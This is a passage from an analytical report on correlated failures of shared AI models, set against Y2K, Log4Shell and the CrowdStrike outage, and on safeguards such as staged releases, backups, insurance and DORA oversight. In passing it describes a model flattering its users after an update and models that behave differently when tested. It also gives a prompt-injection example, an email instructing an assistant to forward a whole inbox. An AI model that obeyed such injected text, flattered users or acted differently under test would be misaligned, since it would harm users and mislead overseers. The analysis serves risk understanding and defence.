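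In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that the main concern is who gets a job, and that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left out whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-third chance of being left out either way (2 of the 6 possible shared rankings, or 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings).

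A shared algorithm can still change who is left out. If it is strongly biased against one group, that whole group may go without jobs. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that a group can also go without jobs under many different algorithms if each prefers somebody else. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second may never get an offer.

They accept that sharing can waste information. In their simulations, a single shared algorithm chose worse candidates than separate algorithms that were each just as accurate. An algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, though they admit that building one may be impractical. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm had one job to fill. The firms hired the best people when they used the newest model from each of five developers. Of the AI-based options, they did worst when they all used a single model picked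 at random. The newest models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but the newest models were accurate enough to make up for it.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument is convincing for jobs, and they think it extends roughly to loans and college places. They leave medicine and criminal justice for later work. The argument seems unlikely to carry over to medical diagnosis, because the number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed. If every hospital's model misses the same kind of tumour, no other patient benefits.

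### Shared mistakes at the same moment

In these studies, researchers gave each model the same questions in the same form and compared the answers. They did not observe organisations failing together. In practice, a hospital and a bank ask different questions, add their own documents and instructions, and sometimes have someone who notices a wrong answer. An error correlation of 0.42 therefore does not measure the chance that two organisations will fail on the same day.

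A correlation of 0.42 between two models' errors gives a rough idea of how much less a second model helps than people might expect. If each model is wrong on 5% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on about 2.2%, or nine times as many. They may still give different wrong answers, which would show that at least one of them is wrong.

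Shared mistakes are more likely to cause trouble all at once when many people ask the affected questions at about the same time. Suppose several models misread the symptoms of a rare disease. Patients with the disease arrive one at a time, so hospitals could repeat the mistake for years without failing together. But if the models all give outdated advice about a tax rule that has just changed, accountants at hundreds of firms could make the same error in the same week. That would be a common-mode failure without an outage or a faulty update. Attackers could also choose when to trigger a shared mistake, since some inputs crafted to mislead one model also work on others.

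The tests do not cover faults that a single company introduces, such as Anthropic's routing error or the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users. A second provider's model is a good backup against such faults, even if the two models usually make similar mistakes, but a much weaker one against errors that both models learned.

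## Where the comparison with AI models holds and where it breaks

The table compares the three software problems with the two ways of supplying an AI model.

| | Y2K | Log4Shell | CrowdStrike | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What organisations share | An assumption about dates | Copies of a library | Updates from one supplier | A model on the provider's computers | Copies of the same weights |
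| What triggers failure | A date | Text from an attacker | A faulty file | An outage, a bad change or an input the model handles badly | An input the model handles badly |
| Warning time | Years | Hours or days | None | Usually none | None for an unknown flaw, longer for a published one |
| How visible the failure is | Mostly obvious, sometimes silent | Often hidden, even after a break-in | Obvious at once | Obvious in an outage, often hidden when answers get worse | Often hidden |
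| How people find the cause | They search programs and set clocks forward | They read the code | They read the crash record | They compare versions, logs and complaints | They test a copy that stays the same |
| How people repair it | Each owner corrects its own programs | Apache issues a correction and each owner installs it | CrowdStrike replaces the file and customers restore their machines | The provider reverses the change for everyone | The developer releases new weights and each user decides whether to install them |

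Neither kind of AI model matches any one of the older cases in every row of the table. Rival models trained on similar data are a third kind, and their closest precedent is Y2K.

### How close the matches are

A hosted model is most like CrowdStrike's product in how it is updated. The supplier makes one change and every customer gets it, often without knowing. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with base models. An update to a base model can carry new errors into a product whose maker does not know about the change and cannot reverse it. A hospital that buys the product is two steps away from the cause.

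The CrowdStrike outage is the closest precedent for a bad change to a shared AI model, but a weaker one for an AI outage. CrowdStrike's file disabled customers' computers, whereas an AI outage takes away one tool and leaves the computers running. A cloud outage is a better precedent for an AI outage. *The AI Resilience Gap* compares reliance on a few AI providers with reliance on a few cloud companies, a dependence that had already led Britain to create special rules for critical suppliers to the financial sector.

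The CrowdStrike crash was an accident, but a shared service can also attract attackers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* models this for financial firms. Each firm that depends on the service makes it a more valuable target, and past a certain number of firms, a rational attacker concentrates on the service instead of the firms. For example, if breaking into the provider costs $5 million and each firm is worth $50,000 to the attacker, the attack is profitable once more than 100 firms use the service. These numbers are illustrative, as are the paper's. A provider with more customers can also afford better defences, which would make the attack more expensive.

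Copies of an open-weight model spread much as Log4j did. There is no complete list of who has them, they may sit inside other products, and old versions can stay in use for years. The comparison is weaker for repairs. A corrected Log4j did much the same job as the old one, but a new version of a model may answer many questions differently, so organizations using it have to test everything that depends on it. Hopkins and colleagues point out that moving to another provider can mean retraining the model, rebuilding the software around it and training staff again. Moving to a newer version of the same model should be easier, though organizations may still prefer to leave a working system alone.

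The flaw in Log4j has a closer counterpart in AI, which affects both hosted and open-weight models. Log4j treated text from strangers as instructions. A language model that reads someone's email can do the same if a message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to another address. This is called *prompt injection*, and Trout and colleagues list attacks of this kind that spread from one AI agent to the next as one way that many agents could fail together. Apache could stop Log4j from looking for placeholders in the messages it logged, but a language model has no separate feature to switch off, because people use it to read text and follow instructions.

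### An assumption nobody wrote down

Y2K and AI models with similar training are the loosest match. The Y2K assumption could be stated in a sentence, and a company could test for it by setting a clock forward. Nobody has a list of the false assumptions that different AI models have learned in common, and researchers disagree about how many there are.

An experiment with AI programmers comes closer to Y2K than the multiple-choice tests do. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program, a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents running 23 models and writing in three programming languages. Ron and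 colleagues ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 115.

Most of the problems came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

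As with Y2K, separate authors wrote the same wrong idea into separate programs. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including every OpenAI Codex program that passed the screening. The choice of supplier therefore mattered a good deal, but variety alone did not remove the shared fault. These results come from only one programming task, with an unusual amount of geometry.

Replacing old computers did not solve the two-digit year problem, though early programmers had expected it to, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. AI developers replace their models much faster, which should remove some faults before they do much harm. But Hammond and colleagues note that developers may train new models on text generated by older models, so a false claim could likewise persist after the model that first generated it is replaced.

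### Why an AI fault can be harder to deal with

When a Windows computer crashed on 19 July 2024, it saved a record of what it had been doing. The example CrowdStrike published identifies the company's driver, the instruction that failed and the memory address it tried to read. Engineers could trace the crash to the missing 21st value, correct the code and announce that the same failure was "now incapable of recurring".

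Developers can trace a software bug to specific lines of code, but not a learned behaviour. When OpenAI's model began to flatter its users in April 2025, the company had no faulty line to delete. It returned to the previous model and had only an early theory about which parts of the training were responsible. An AI developer can train a model to flatter people less, but it cannot check a single value and promise that the behaviour will never come back.

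This difference applies only to faults in the model itself. The routing error that affected Claude in 2025 and the bug that later made Claude Code forgetful were in ordinary software, so Anthropic's engineers could find and correct the code. Both resemble the CrowdStrike outage more than the flattery episode does. A user who gets a poor answer cannot tell which kind of fault caused it.

The cause of a failure can also be in another company's system. Hopkins and colleagues describe products in which one firm's model passes its output to another's. Many causes can lead to the same final answer, so the answer doesn't reveal where the fault occurred. The firm that sells the product can blame the model provider, which can blame the way the firm used its model. Log4j was just as deep inside some products, but anyone who found the file could look up whether that version had the flaw.

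People have to agree that something is a fault before they can correct it. In the case of Y2K, a program that calculated the age of someone born in 1995 as −95 in the year 2000 was clearly wrong. Faults in AI models can be harder to agree on, because a task such as summarizing a patient's medical history has no single correct answer. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a shop whose chatbot refuses to discuss cleaning products or BB guns because the underlying model's developer considers those topics unsafe. The model is working as the developer intended, but the shop is losing customers. If the developer relaxes the rule, a school that uses the same model may see the change as a new fault.

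Even very precise instructions leave gaps. The missile-defence experiment used a detailed specification, first defined by NASA, that left open how to measure one of the angles. Two mathematically equivalent methods gave different answers in borderline cases because the program treated nearly equal numbers as equal. Most requests to a language model are far vaguer than this specification.

Tests of an AI model therefore cover only part of what its users expect from it. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in the test may not carry over. CrowdStrike's tests were incomplete too, but being tested did not change how its software behaved.

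A wrong answer from an AI model can also look exactly like a right one, as when a bad summary arrives on time and in the usual format. Y2K caused silent errors too, such as the wrong Down's syndrome risks that British hospitals gave to pregnant women, but these were a small part of its known failures. Silent errors may well be the larger part of AI failures, though nobody has counted them.

A second AI model can check the first one's output, but it may have the same blind spot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers companies that use AI to write, defend and test software. If the models all tend to overlook the same flaw, the one that writes the program can introduce it, the one that defends the program can miss it, and the one that tests the program can leave it untested.

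Suppose a model makes 1,000 mistakes in a batch of loan summaries, and a second model catches 90% of the mistakes it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 100 remain. If 400 come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the second model misses those and 60 of the other 600, so 460 remain. Adding more checkers of the same kind removes some of the 60 but none of the 400.

Using more copies of a model can make people trust a shared mistake more. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) cites evidence that when similar models debate a question, they tend to settle on the majority view. If most of them learned the same misconception, the debate ends in a confident wrong answer.

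CrowdStrike's Content Validator also shared a mistake with the file it was checking, but once engineers knew about the mismatch, they could count the values themselves. A bank that suspects its AI checker shares a misunderstanding with the model it checks needs another source of the right answer, such as an experienced loan officer.

### Why an AI fault can be easier to contain

A hosted model does not run on the customer's computer, so the computer still works when the model fails. Software can sometimes send a failed request to another provider within seconds. An airline could not do this in July 2024 if its check-in computers had crashed. Switching models is quick only if somebody has prepared for it, because instructions written for one model may work less well with another. Hopkins and colleagues expect the move to be expensive for a product built closely around one model.

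The provider of a hosted model can also undo a change without touching anyone's machine. CrowdStrike withdrew its file much faster than OpenAI withdrew its flattering model, but CrowdStrike's customers then had to restore their computers, and OpenAI's did not. A hosted service can therefore recover as quickly as the provider can fix it, without waiting for each customer to make repairs.

The names "Claude" and "ChatGPT" also each cover many versions and systems. The routing error affected only some requests to Claude, and the changes that made Claude Code worse did not affect companies that used the API. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, crashed the computers that loaded it even though they had different hardware and versions of Windows.

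Finally, organisations use the same model for different tasks and surround it with different software, so a fault in the model can harm one organisation and not another. A mistake about medical doses does not affect an airline. A bank may guard against errors by giving the model strict instructions, checking that every figure in its answer appears in the original document, and having an employee approve the result. The harm from Log4j's flaw also varied, since outsiders could not reach some copies.

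### A hospital, a bank and an airline

Suppose a British hospital, a bank and an airline use the same hosted model. The hospital uses it to summarise patients' records for doctors, the bank to pick out the terms of loan contracts, and the airline to rebook passengers who send messages. One Monday, the model is down from nine until noon.

The hospital's doctors read the records themselves and finish their rounds late. The bank leaves its contracts until the afternoon. The airline has the most urgent problem, because a passenger with a noon flight can't wait and its telephone staff can't handle thousands of extra calls. If it has tested its system with a second provider, it can send the messages there almost at once. Otherwise, its problem lasts until the original provider repairs the fault at noon. All three organisations then have the model back without sending anyone to restart a machine.

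Hardly any of the difficulties specific to AI matter in this outage. Everybody can see that the model is down and agrees that it should be working, so nobody needs a second model to confirm the failure. If the bank has its own separate copy, it keeps the service. Comparing this outage to CrowdStrike's would overstate its severity.

People can fall back on manual work during an outage only if doctors still read records and the airline still has telephone staff. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, warns that AI may replace manual controls or leave people without the skills to use them, and mentions driverless cars with no steering wheel. A three-hour outage will do more harm if the airline has already closed its call centre.

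Now suppose that the model stays up on Monday, but an update from the provider makes it sometimes read British dates in the American order, so that it takes 03/04 to mean 4 March instead of 3 April. It could confuse only 132 days of the year, because a date such as 25/04 has no American reading and 04/04 means the same either way. If it gets 1% of those wrong, and all days of the year are equally common, it misreads about one date in 280.

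| | Dates the model reads each day | Wrong dates each day | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 500 | about 2 | A doctor who checks the full record |
| Bank | 1,000 | about 4 | A borrower whose payment leaves on the wrong day |
| Airline | 20,000 | about 72 | A passenger who reads the new booking |

The provider could easily miss this before the release. A test with 200 random dates has a 48% chance of showing no mistakes. The new version may even read American customers' dates better, which could raise its overall score.

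The airline is likely to notice first, since 72 passengers a day get the wrong booking. Its engineers add an instruction that the day comes before the month in all dates, and the complaints stop. They have no reason to think of the hospital, which they may not know uses the same model, and they might not tell the provider either. The organisation with the most evidence repairs only its own system, and the others continue with the fault.

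The hospital's two mistakes a day could be the most harmful, for instance if a summary gives the wrong date that a patient stopped taking a drug. Suppose the hospital has a second copy of the model check each summary against the original record. The second copy misreads the date 03/04 in the same way and approves the summary. The hospital could switch to another provider in seconds, but it sees no reason to because the check found no error.

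If the provider discovers the problem after three weeks, it can roll back the update without learning which part of the training caused it. The rollback stops new mistakes for every customer, but about 38 faulty summaries remain in the hospital's files, and somebody has to find them among more than 10,000.

Differences between the customers would limit the damage. If the bank runs an older version, its four mistakes a day disappear, and if the hospital's software writes the month as a word, the hospital is safe too. But these differences also make the cause harder to find, because a fault that shows up only at the airline looks like the airline's own. CrowdStrike's customers knew within hours that they all had the same problem. The comparison with CrowdStrike therefore overstates the danger of the outage and understates that of the date errors, for which the hospitals with the faulty Down's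 syndrome calculation are a better precedent.

### Could AI be told to vary its work?

Organisations use shared AI models directly, but models also write a growing part of the software that everyone depends on, and help to defend it. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers whether this will make computer systems more alike.

He separates two kinds of weakness. A *systemic* weakness sits in a component that many others rely on, and his examples include Log4j. A *systematic* weakness appears in many separate places because people keep using the same method. For instance, if a popular programming website shows an unsafe way to handle passwords, thousands of programmers may copy it into unrelated programs. Y2K was a systematic weakness.

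AI could make it more common for many systems to share the same weakness. If a model learns an unsafe coding method from a website and then writes code for thousands of companies, it will repeat the method more widely than any single programmer could. Similarly, if a few AI systems choose the same security settings for many organisations, an attacker who finds a gap in those settings can use it against all of them.

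Lohn also argues that AI may be well suited to solving this problem. A company could instruct a model to vary its designs, which would be hard to arrange among thousands of human programmers. Developers can also adjust how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Human programmers often copy code exactly, which a model may do less. He adds that any increase in the problem should be judged against today's internet, which already depends on a few operating systems, cloud companies and antivirus suppliers. He doesn't predict which effect will be stronger, and calls his assessments preliminary.

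Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, have since tested something close to this. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Some prompts were plain, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some asked for an unconventional or creative solution. The researchers then checked whether the programs failed the same tests.

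The overlap between two programs is measured by how many standard deviations their number of shared failures is above the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests at random, they should share 4 × 4/10, or 1.6, failures on average. Sharing all 4 is 3 standard deviations above that. The average across all pairs was 2.04 standard deviations, so shared failures were common. Using different prompts lowered this average by only 0.03, and using different models lowered it by 0.36, which still leaves most of the overlap.

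Asking for unusual solutions also made the programs slightly less reliable. About 38% passed every test, compared with 40% for the plain request. The programs looked somewhat different, especially when different models wrote them, but they often failed on the same inputs. The overlap in failures was even greater on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a program had to accept, where a backup would be most useful.

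This is evidence against Lohn's suggestion that a simple instruction could be enough, but it doesn't rule out the broader idea. Nogueira and colleagues tried only one such instruction, and several of their models were small or old. Their problems also had a single correct result, so programs could differ only in how they reached it. Many security choices have several good answers. If a model gives each company a different safe layout for its network, an attacker has to study each layout separately, even though the model itself has not changed.

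Combining programs gave more encouraging results. Nogueira and colleagues had groups of five programs vote on each answer, which raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That gain was 44% of what they would have expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five programs, the figure was only 24%.

Ron and colleagues found a larger benefit when they formed every possible group of three from their 48 missile-defence programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times in a million and a group failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times.

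Nearly all the failures that remained after voting seem to come from one shared mistake. Eighteen of the programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups would contain at least two of them, and their votes would fail on those inputs. The average across all groups would be 131 failures, which matches the result. Voting is very good at removing errors peculiar to one program, but it can't remove an error that most of the voters share.

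### What two mild outcomes imply for warnings about AI

Y2K and Log4Shell both did less harm than many people feared, which can make similar warnings about AI easy to discount. There are also other reasons to be sceptical of such warnings. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* argues that frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, and that companies and commentators seeking attention have created a self-reinforcing cycle of warnings. Suppliers and consultants exaggerated the Y2K threat for similar reasons.

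TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past* gives the usual reply that when people prevent the worst harms, the warnings may later look hysterical. That is true, but anyone whose prediction fails can say the same. Asking how much the absence of those harms should change someone's mind helps distinguish a warning that worked from one that was wrong.

If people act on a warning and no disaster follows, that is only weak evidence that the warning was unsound. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all such warnings are sound, and that if nobody acts, disaster follows a sound warning nine times in ten and an unsound one never. If nobody acts and nothing happens, the chance that the warning was sound drops from 50% to 9%. If people make repairs that cut the chance of disaster after a sound warning to one in ten, and nothing happens, it drops only to 47%.

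South Korea and Russia did little about Y2K and suffered little harm, but The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that fixes made elsewhere protected them too. An AI provider's fixes likewise reach customers who never asked for them, which makes it harder to learn from customers who took no precautions.

The harm may also be larger than the record suggests. When the Senate's Y2K committee closed in 2000, its chairman, Robert Bennett, said the press had underreported trouble abroad because many people were too embarrassed to talk about it (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). The Cyber Safety Review Board had similar trouble with Log4Shell and noted that, unlike transport accident investigators, it had no crash site to visit. Faults that make an AI model slightly worse leave even less to inspect. But poor records are not evidence that the harm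 was serious, and people would have noticed a failure as large as the shutdown of a national power grid.

Y2K and Log4Shell are useful examples of how forecasts go wrong. To predict the harm from a shared fault, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the fault is, how many organisations it reaches, how many of them have no other way to do the work, and how badly each one suffers. These estimates are multiplied together, so if each is three times too high, the forecast is 81 times too high. The Y2K forecasts for embedded chips were wrong by much more than a factor of 81 on the failure rate alone. With Log4Shell, people were right that the library was almost everywhere, but attackers seem to have done less with the vulnerability than expected.

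Forecasts about AI could easily repeat this error. Three companies hold most of the market, and two models often make the same mistakes. These facts are evidence of how far a fault could spread, but they don't show how likely a serious fault is or how much harm it would do. A prediction of disaster needs estimates of all three.

Y2K and Log4Shell are not a fair sample, because they are famous partly for the warnings about them. No public campaign had warned about CrowdStrike's faulty file. A list of failed predictions leaves out the disasters that nobody predicted, so it makes worry seem less justified than it is.

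Cyberattacks have usually been more of a nuisance than a disaster, though a few have cost billions of dollars. Lohn thinks it unwise to expect this to continue. The most capable governments may have held back during a period of relative peace, and people have kept some of their most dangerous equipment off the internet. Either could change, and such equipment is less likely to stay offline as organisations give AI systems more to do.

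Bengio and colleagues call the choice this leaves governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, but people may suffer harm while they wait for conclusive evidence. "Fix on failure", the policy John Quiggin favoured for most Y2K faults, should work for an AI outage at an organisation that can manage without the model for a morning. It is a poor plan for the hospital with the wrong dates, which wouldn't fix the fault because it doesn't know that anything has failed.

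## Which safeguards carry over to shared AI models

The hospital with the wrong dates needs someone to catch the fault before the update arrives, or at least to warn it afterwards. After Y2K, Log4Shell and the CrowdStrike outage, people proposed or adopted staged releases, component lists, backups, supervision of important suppliers and investigations of failures. AI companies and their customers can use all of these, but most work better when a model stops than when it keeps running and gets things wrong.

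### Trying a change on a few users first

CrowdStrike now sends new content to a small group of machines before the rest. An AI provider can do the same by giving a new model 1% of requests and comparing its answers with the old model's.

A small group of computers is enough to catch a crash. Even a fault that crashed one computer in 100 would have a 99% chance of appearing in a group of 500.

Rare mistakes are much harder to catch. Suppose a new model makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 10,000 answers and the provider checks 5,000 answers. The chance that all 5,000 are free of the mistake is 0.9999^5000, or about 61%, so the provider has only about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 answers. If the model then gives 10 million answers a day, it makes the mistake about 1,000 times a day.

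Somebody also has to notice the mistake and report it. If users report one such mistake in 20, the chance that the trial produces a report is about 2.5%. Total error counts don't help either, because a model that already gets 1% of answers wrong will make about 50 mistakes in 5,000 answers, give or take seven, and the new fault adds only half a mistake on average.

The choice of users for a trial matters as much as their number. If the provider first gave American customers the update that misreads British dates, it would see no problem. In April 2025, OpenAI tried its flattering model on a small group of users, and they liked it. A trial still limits the harm from a fault that people find slowly, because releasing an update to 1% of customers for a week exposes far fewer of them than releasing it to everyone.

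Changes to models and software cause only some outages. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software companies between January 2025 and October 2026. Among outages lasting one to 24 hours for which model developers gave a cause, 20% were due to a new release or changed setting and 27% to a cloud supplier. Overload, software bugs and network routing caused most of the rest. These shares may be unrepresentative, because 95% of the companies' status reports gave no root cause.

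A careful AI provider also depends on how its suppliers release their changes. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* describes two failures after the CrowdStrike outage. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a policy with blank fields worldwide within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. In November 2025, Cloudflare sent an oversized file to its whole network, which made its traffic software fail.

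Customers can run their own staged rollout if the provider lets them stay on an older version while they test the new one, as the Pentagon did with Claude. This works only until the provider retires the old version. Trout and colleagues warn that withdrawing a widely used model can change the risks of many businesses at once.

### What an AI inventory has to record

A software bill of materials that gives only an AI model's name is not enough, as several of the earlier episodes show.

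| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Did we use GPT-4o during the flattering update? |
| Software and instructions around the model | Did we use Claude Code, which got worse in spring 2026, or the API, which did not? |
| Company that runs the model | Could the host have changed our open-weight model? |
| Cloud supplier and computing site | Do our main model and our backup depend on the same place, such as the Memphis data centre? |

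The company that runs a model affects how well it works. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some hosts of open-weight models responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests and others to nearly 5%. It therefore treats each combination of host and model as a separate service. Tauschek, of the research firm Info-Tech, would also list the sign-in service, the network route and any other system the model needs.

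CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, added sections for AI models in 2023 and 2024. Suppliers now have a common way to describe a model, but it helps little if they leave out the version, as some did with Log4j. Broader AI standards don't necessarily fill the gap. AIUC-1, one of four schemes that Trout and colleagues compare, certifies AI agents but has no controls for the cloud and model providers those agents depend on.

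European finance already has a partial inventory of a kind nobody had for Log4j. Banks and insurers must keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and regulators have combined them to identify the most important suppliers, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. But a bank's contract with the maker of a note-taking product doesn't have to show which model the product currently uses.

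The provider of a hosted model has an advantage over Apache because it knows who pays for its service. If it discovers the date fault, it can write to the airline and to the company that made the hospital's software. That company then has to tell the hospital. An inventory speeds up this last step, but it can't reveal a fault that nobody has found. It also goes out of date if a provider changes a model and keeps the old name.

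### Switching to another provider

Wu's registry gives a rough idea of how much a backup provider could help with outages. Over nearly 16,000 hours (22 months), Anthropic's services for developers had about 838 hours of full or partial disruption and OpenAI's had 887, or a little over 5% of the time each. If the two companies' disruptions were independent, they would have overlapped about 0.3% of the time, or some 46 hours.

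A shared supplier weakens this protection. If 27% of each company's disrupted time came from a cloud service that both used, both would be disrupted at once about 1.6% of the time, more than five times as often. This assumption is pessimistic because Anthropic rents from several cloud companies. But two suppliers can easily turn out to depend on the same infrastructure. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, several Cloudflare services also failed because they relied on storage that went down with it.

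Switching providers can also lose information. Pandey and Singh (2026) tested this in *ContinuityBench*. They wrote 150 conversations in which the user mentions a fact early on, such as a liking for Thai food, and asks about it at the end. At that point they simulated a failure of OpenAI's model and sent the question to Anthropic's. They ran the whole set five times.

When Pandey and Singh's software sent the second model only the last message, the model recalled the fact in none of the 750 cases. When it sent the whole conversation, the model recalled the fact in 744. The first result was almost guaranteed, because each question depended on something the second model had never seen. It may also exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. Pandey and Singh say that LiteLLM, a common program for switching between providers, forwards the request unchanged, and by convention a request already contains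 the whole conversation.

Their more useful finding was accidental. They had first tried Google's Gemini as a backup, on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. A hundred conversations switched to it at once, those whose requests were rejected retried every two seconds, and the system crashed. A hundred conversations retrying at that rate would send 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The remedy is for each program to wait longer after every rejection and add a random delay, so that they don't all retry at once. Even then, Gemini would have needed nearly seven minutes to answer 100 requests under that limit.

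Paying customers get higher limits, but the same thing could happen to a whole industry. If three providers each handle a third of the traffic and one fails, the other two must each take on 50% more. Tauschek warns that automatic switching could overload them, so one provider's outage could spread to the others. Pandey and Singh both work for Metriqual, which makes software for switching between providers, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on their product.

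The software also has to detect when to switch to a backup. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found hosts that marked a request as successful even though the reply contained an error message. A program that switches only when it receives a failure code would keep using the broken service. A wrong date in a reply is even harder to detect, and the backup may make the same mistake.

According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a backup ready, but Wu's data give some reason to doubt that these backups work smoothly. He studied people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer of them released a new program that day, and about 15% fewer did over four days. If nearly all of them could switch to a backup without trouble, the drop should have been smaller, though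 the estimates are imprecise.

Trading programs that were already running kept working during the outage. Their owners apparently used AI to write the programs but not to make each trade, because a hosted model would be too slow for that. The outage therefore delayed their work but did not stop their business. Other organisations could protect themselves by keeping models out of tasks that can't wait.

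### What insurers leave out

Insurance could pay for some of the harm that these measures miss. But according to Trout and colleagues, because one fault could hit many clients, insurers currently exclude some losses, such as those from a large outage at a model provider, and limit payouts, usually to tens of millions of dollars.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients and covers each for up to $20 million. If one faulty model caused every client the maximum loss, the insurer would owe $20 billion. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could pay losses in the low tens of billions, though with strain, and that governments would have to cover most of any much larger loss. By that standard, the losses from the CrowdStrike outage, which Parametrix estimated at $5.4 billion, were manageable.

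The exclusions may leave customers without cover for a failure they share with everyone else. Many don't know whether they are covered. In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that did not explicitly address AI. An insurer would also struggle to enforce an exclusion without detailed records showing whether a mistake came from the provider's model or the customer's own software.

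Insurers can fund safety testing as well as pay claims. In 1894, American fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a common condition for getting cover. Trout and colleagues want insurers to fund similar work on AI, including estimates of how much a shared failure would cost. They argue that no single company has enough reason to pay for this research, because everyone would benefit from it. Three of them, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains AIUC-1, so they have an interest in this market's growth. Even so, they recommend that insurers exclude failures at model providers for now, which means that people who want to expand AI insurance don't yet think they can price this risk.

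### Rules for suppliers to banks

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising shared suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets them directly oversee important technology companies as well as the banks that use them. In November 2025 they named 19 such companies, including cloud, data-centre and network providers, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). None was a specialist AI developer like OpenAI or Anthropic.

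That may change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to come under DORA. Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) reports the same expectation. The officials were making a prediction and had not yet named any developer.

Britain has a similar system for what it calls *critical third parties*. The first four, from July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government added five more in November. Again, none is a specialist AI developer. Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, but British regulators oversee only the services that the financial system depends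 on, so it isn't clear how many of these models the regulators will examine.

Regulators can demand information from the major technology providers they oversee, assess how well they would cope with a failure, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. This could help with outages, because a regulator could ask two model providers where their computers are and discover that a bank's main model and its backup share a building. A regulator is less likely to discover that a model misreads dates. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that the oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms.

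Another problem is that the leading AI developers are mostly American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies. The slow pace of regulation may be a bigger problem. Britain passed its law in 2023, but the first designations took effect only in July 2026, months after a cloud outage disrupted many financial firms in October 2025. AI companies release several generations of models in three years.

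The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed only a third of technology failures to suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). But these failures deserve more attention than their number suggests, because they are the most likely to hit many banks at once. The rules also apply only to services supplied to financial firms. A hospital using the same model would benefit if the provider improved its service for everyone, but no financial regulator would be checking on the hospital's behalf.

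### Finding out what went wrong

After a plane crash, investigators publish what happened so other airlines can avoid the same failure. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) tried to do the same for Log4Shell. It later reported that its review had taken nearly 136 days instead of the planned 90. The Board had too few staff, and its members filled the gaps in their own time.

Some organisations refused to answer the Cyber Safety Review Board's questions about Log4Shell, and the Board had no power to make them. It asked Congress for a limited power to demand evidence. The Board called Log4Shell an "easy" case for cooperation, since thousands of organisations had the flaw and few were under investigation for it. A review of a faulty AI model would probably be harder, because most of the evidence would belong to one company that might be facing lawsuits.

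Congress had not granted that power when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of the Board and of the department's other advisory committees in January 2025. The dismissals halted the Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

Investigators of AI failures therefore rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish. Wu's registry helps by collecting their status reports in one place. It is little help with silent faults, because a company usually posts a status report only when it knows something is wrong.

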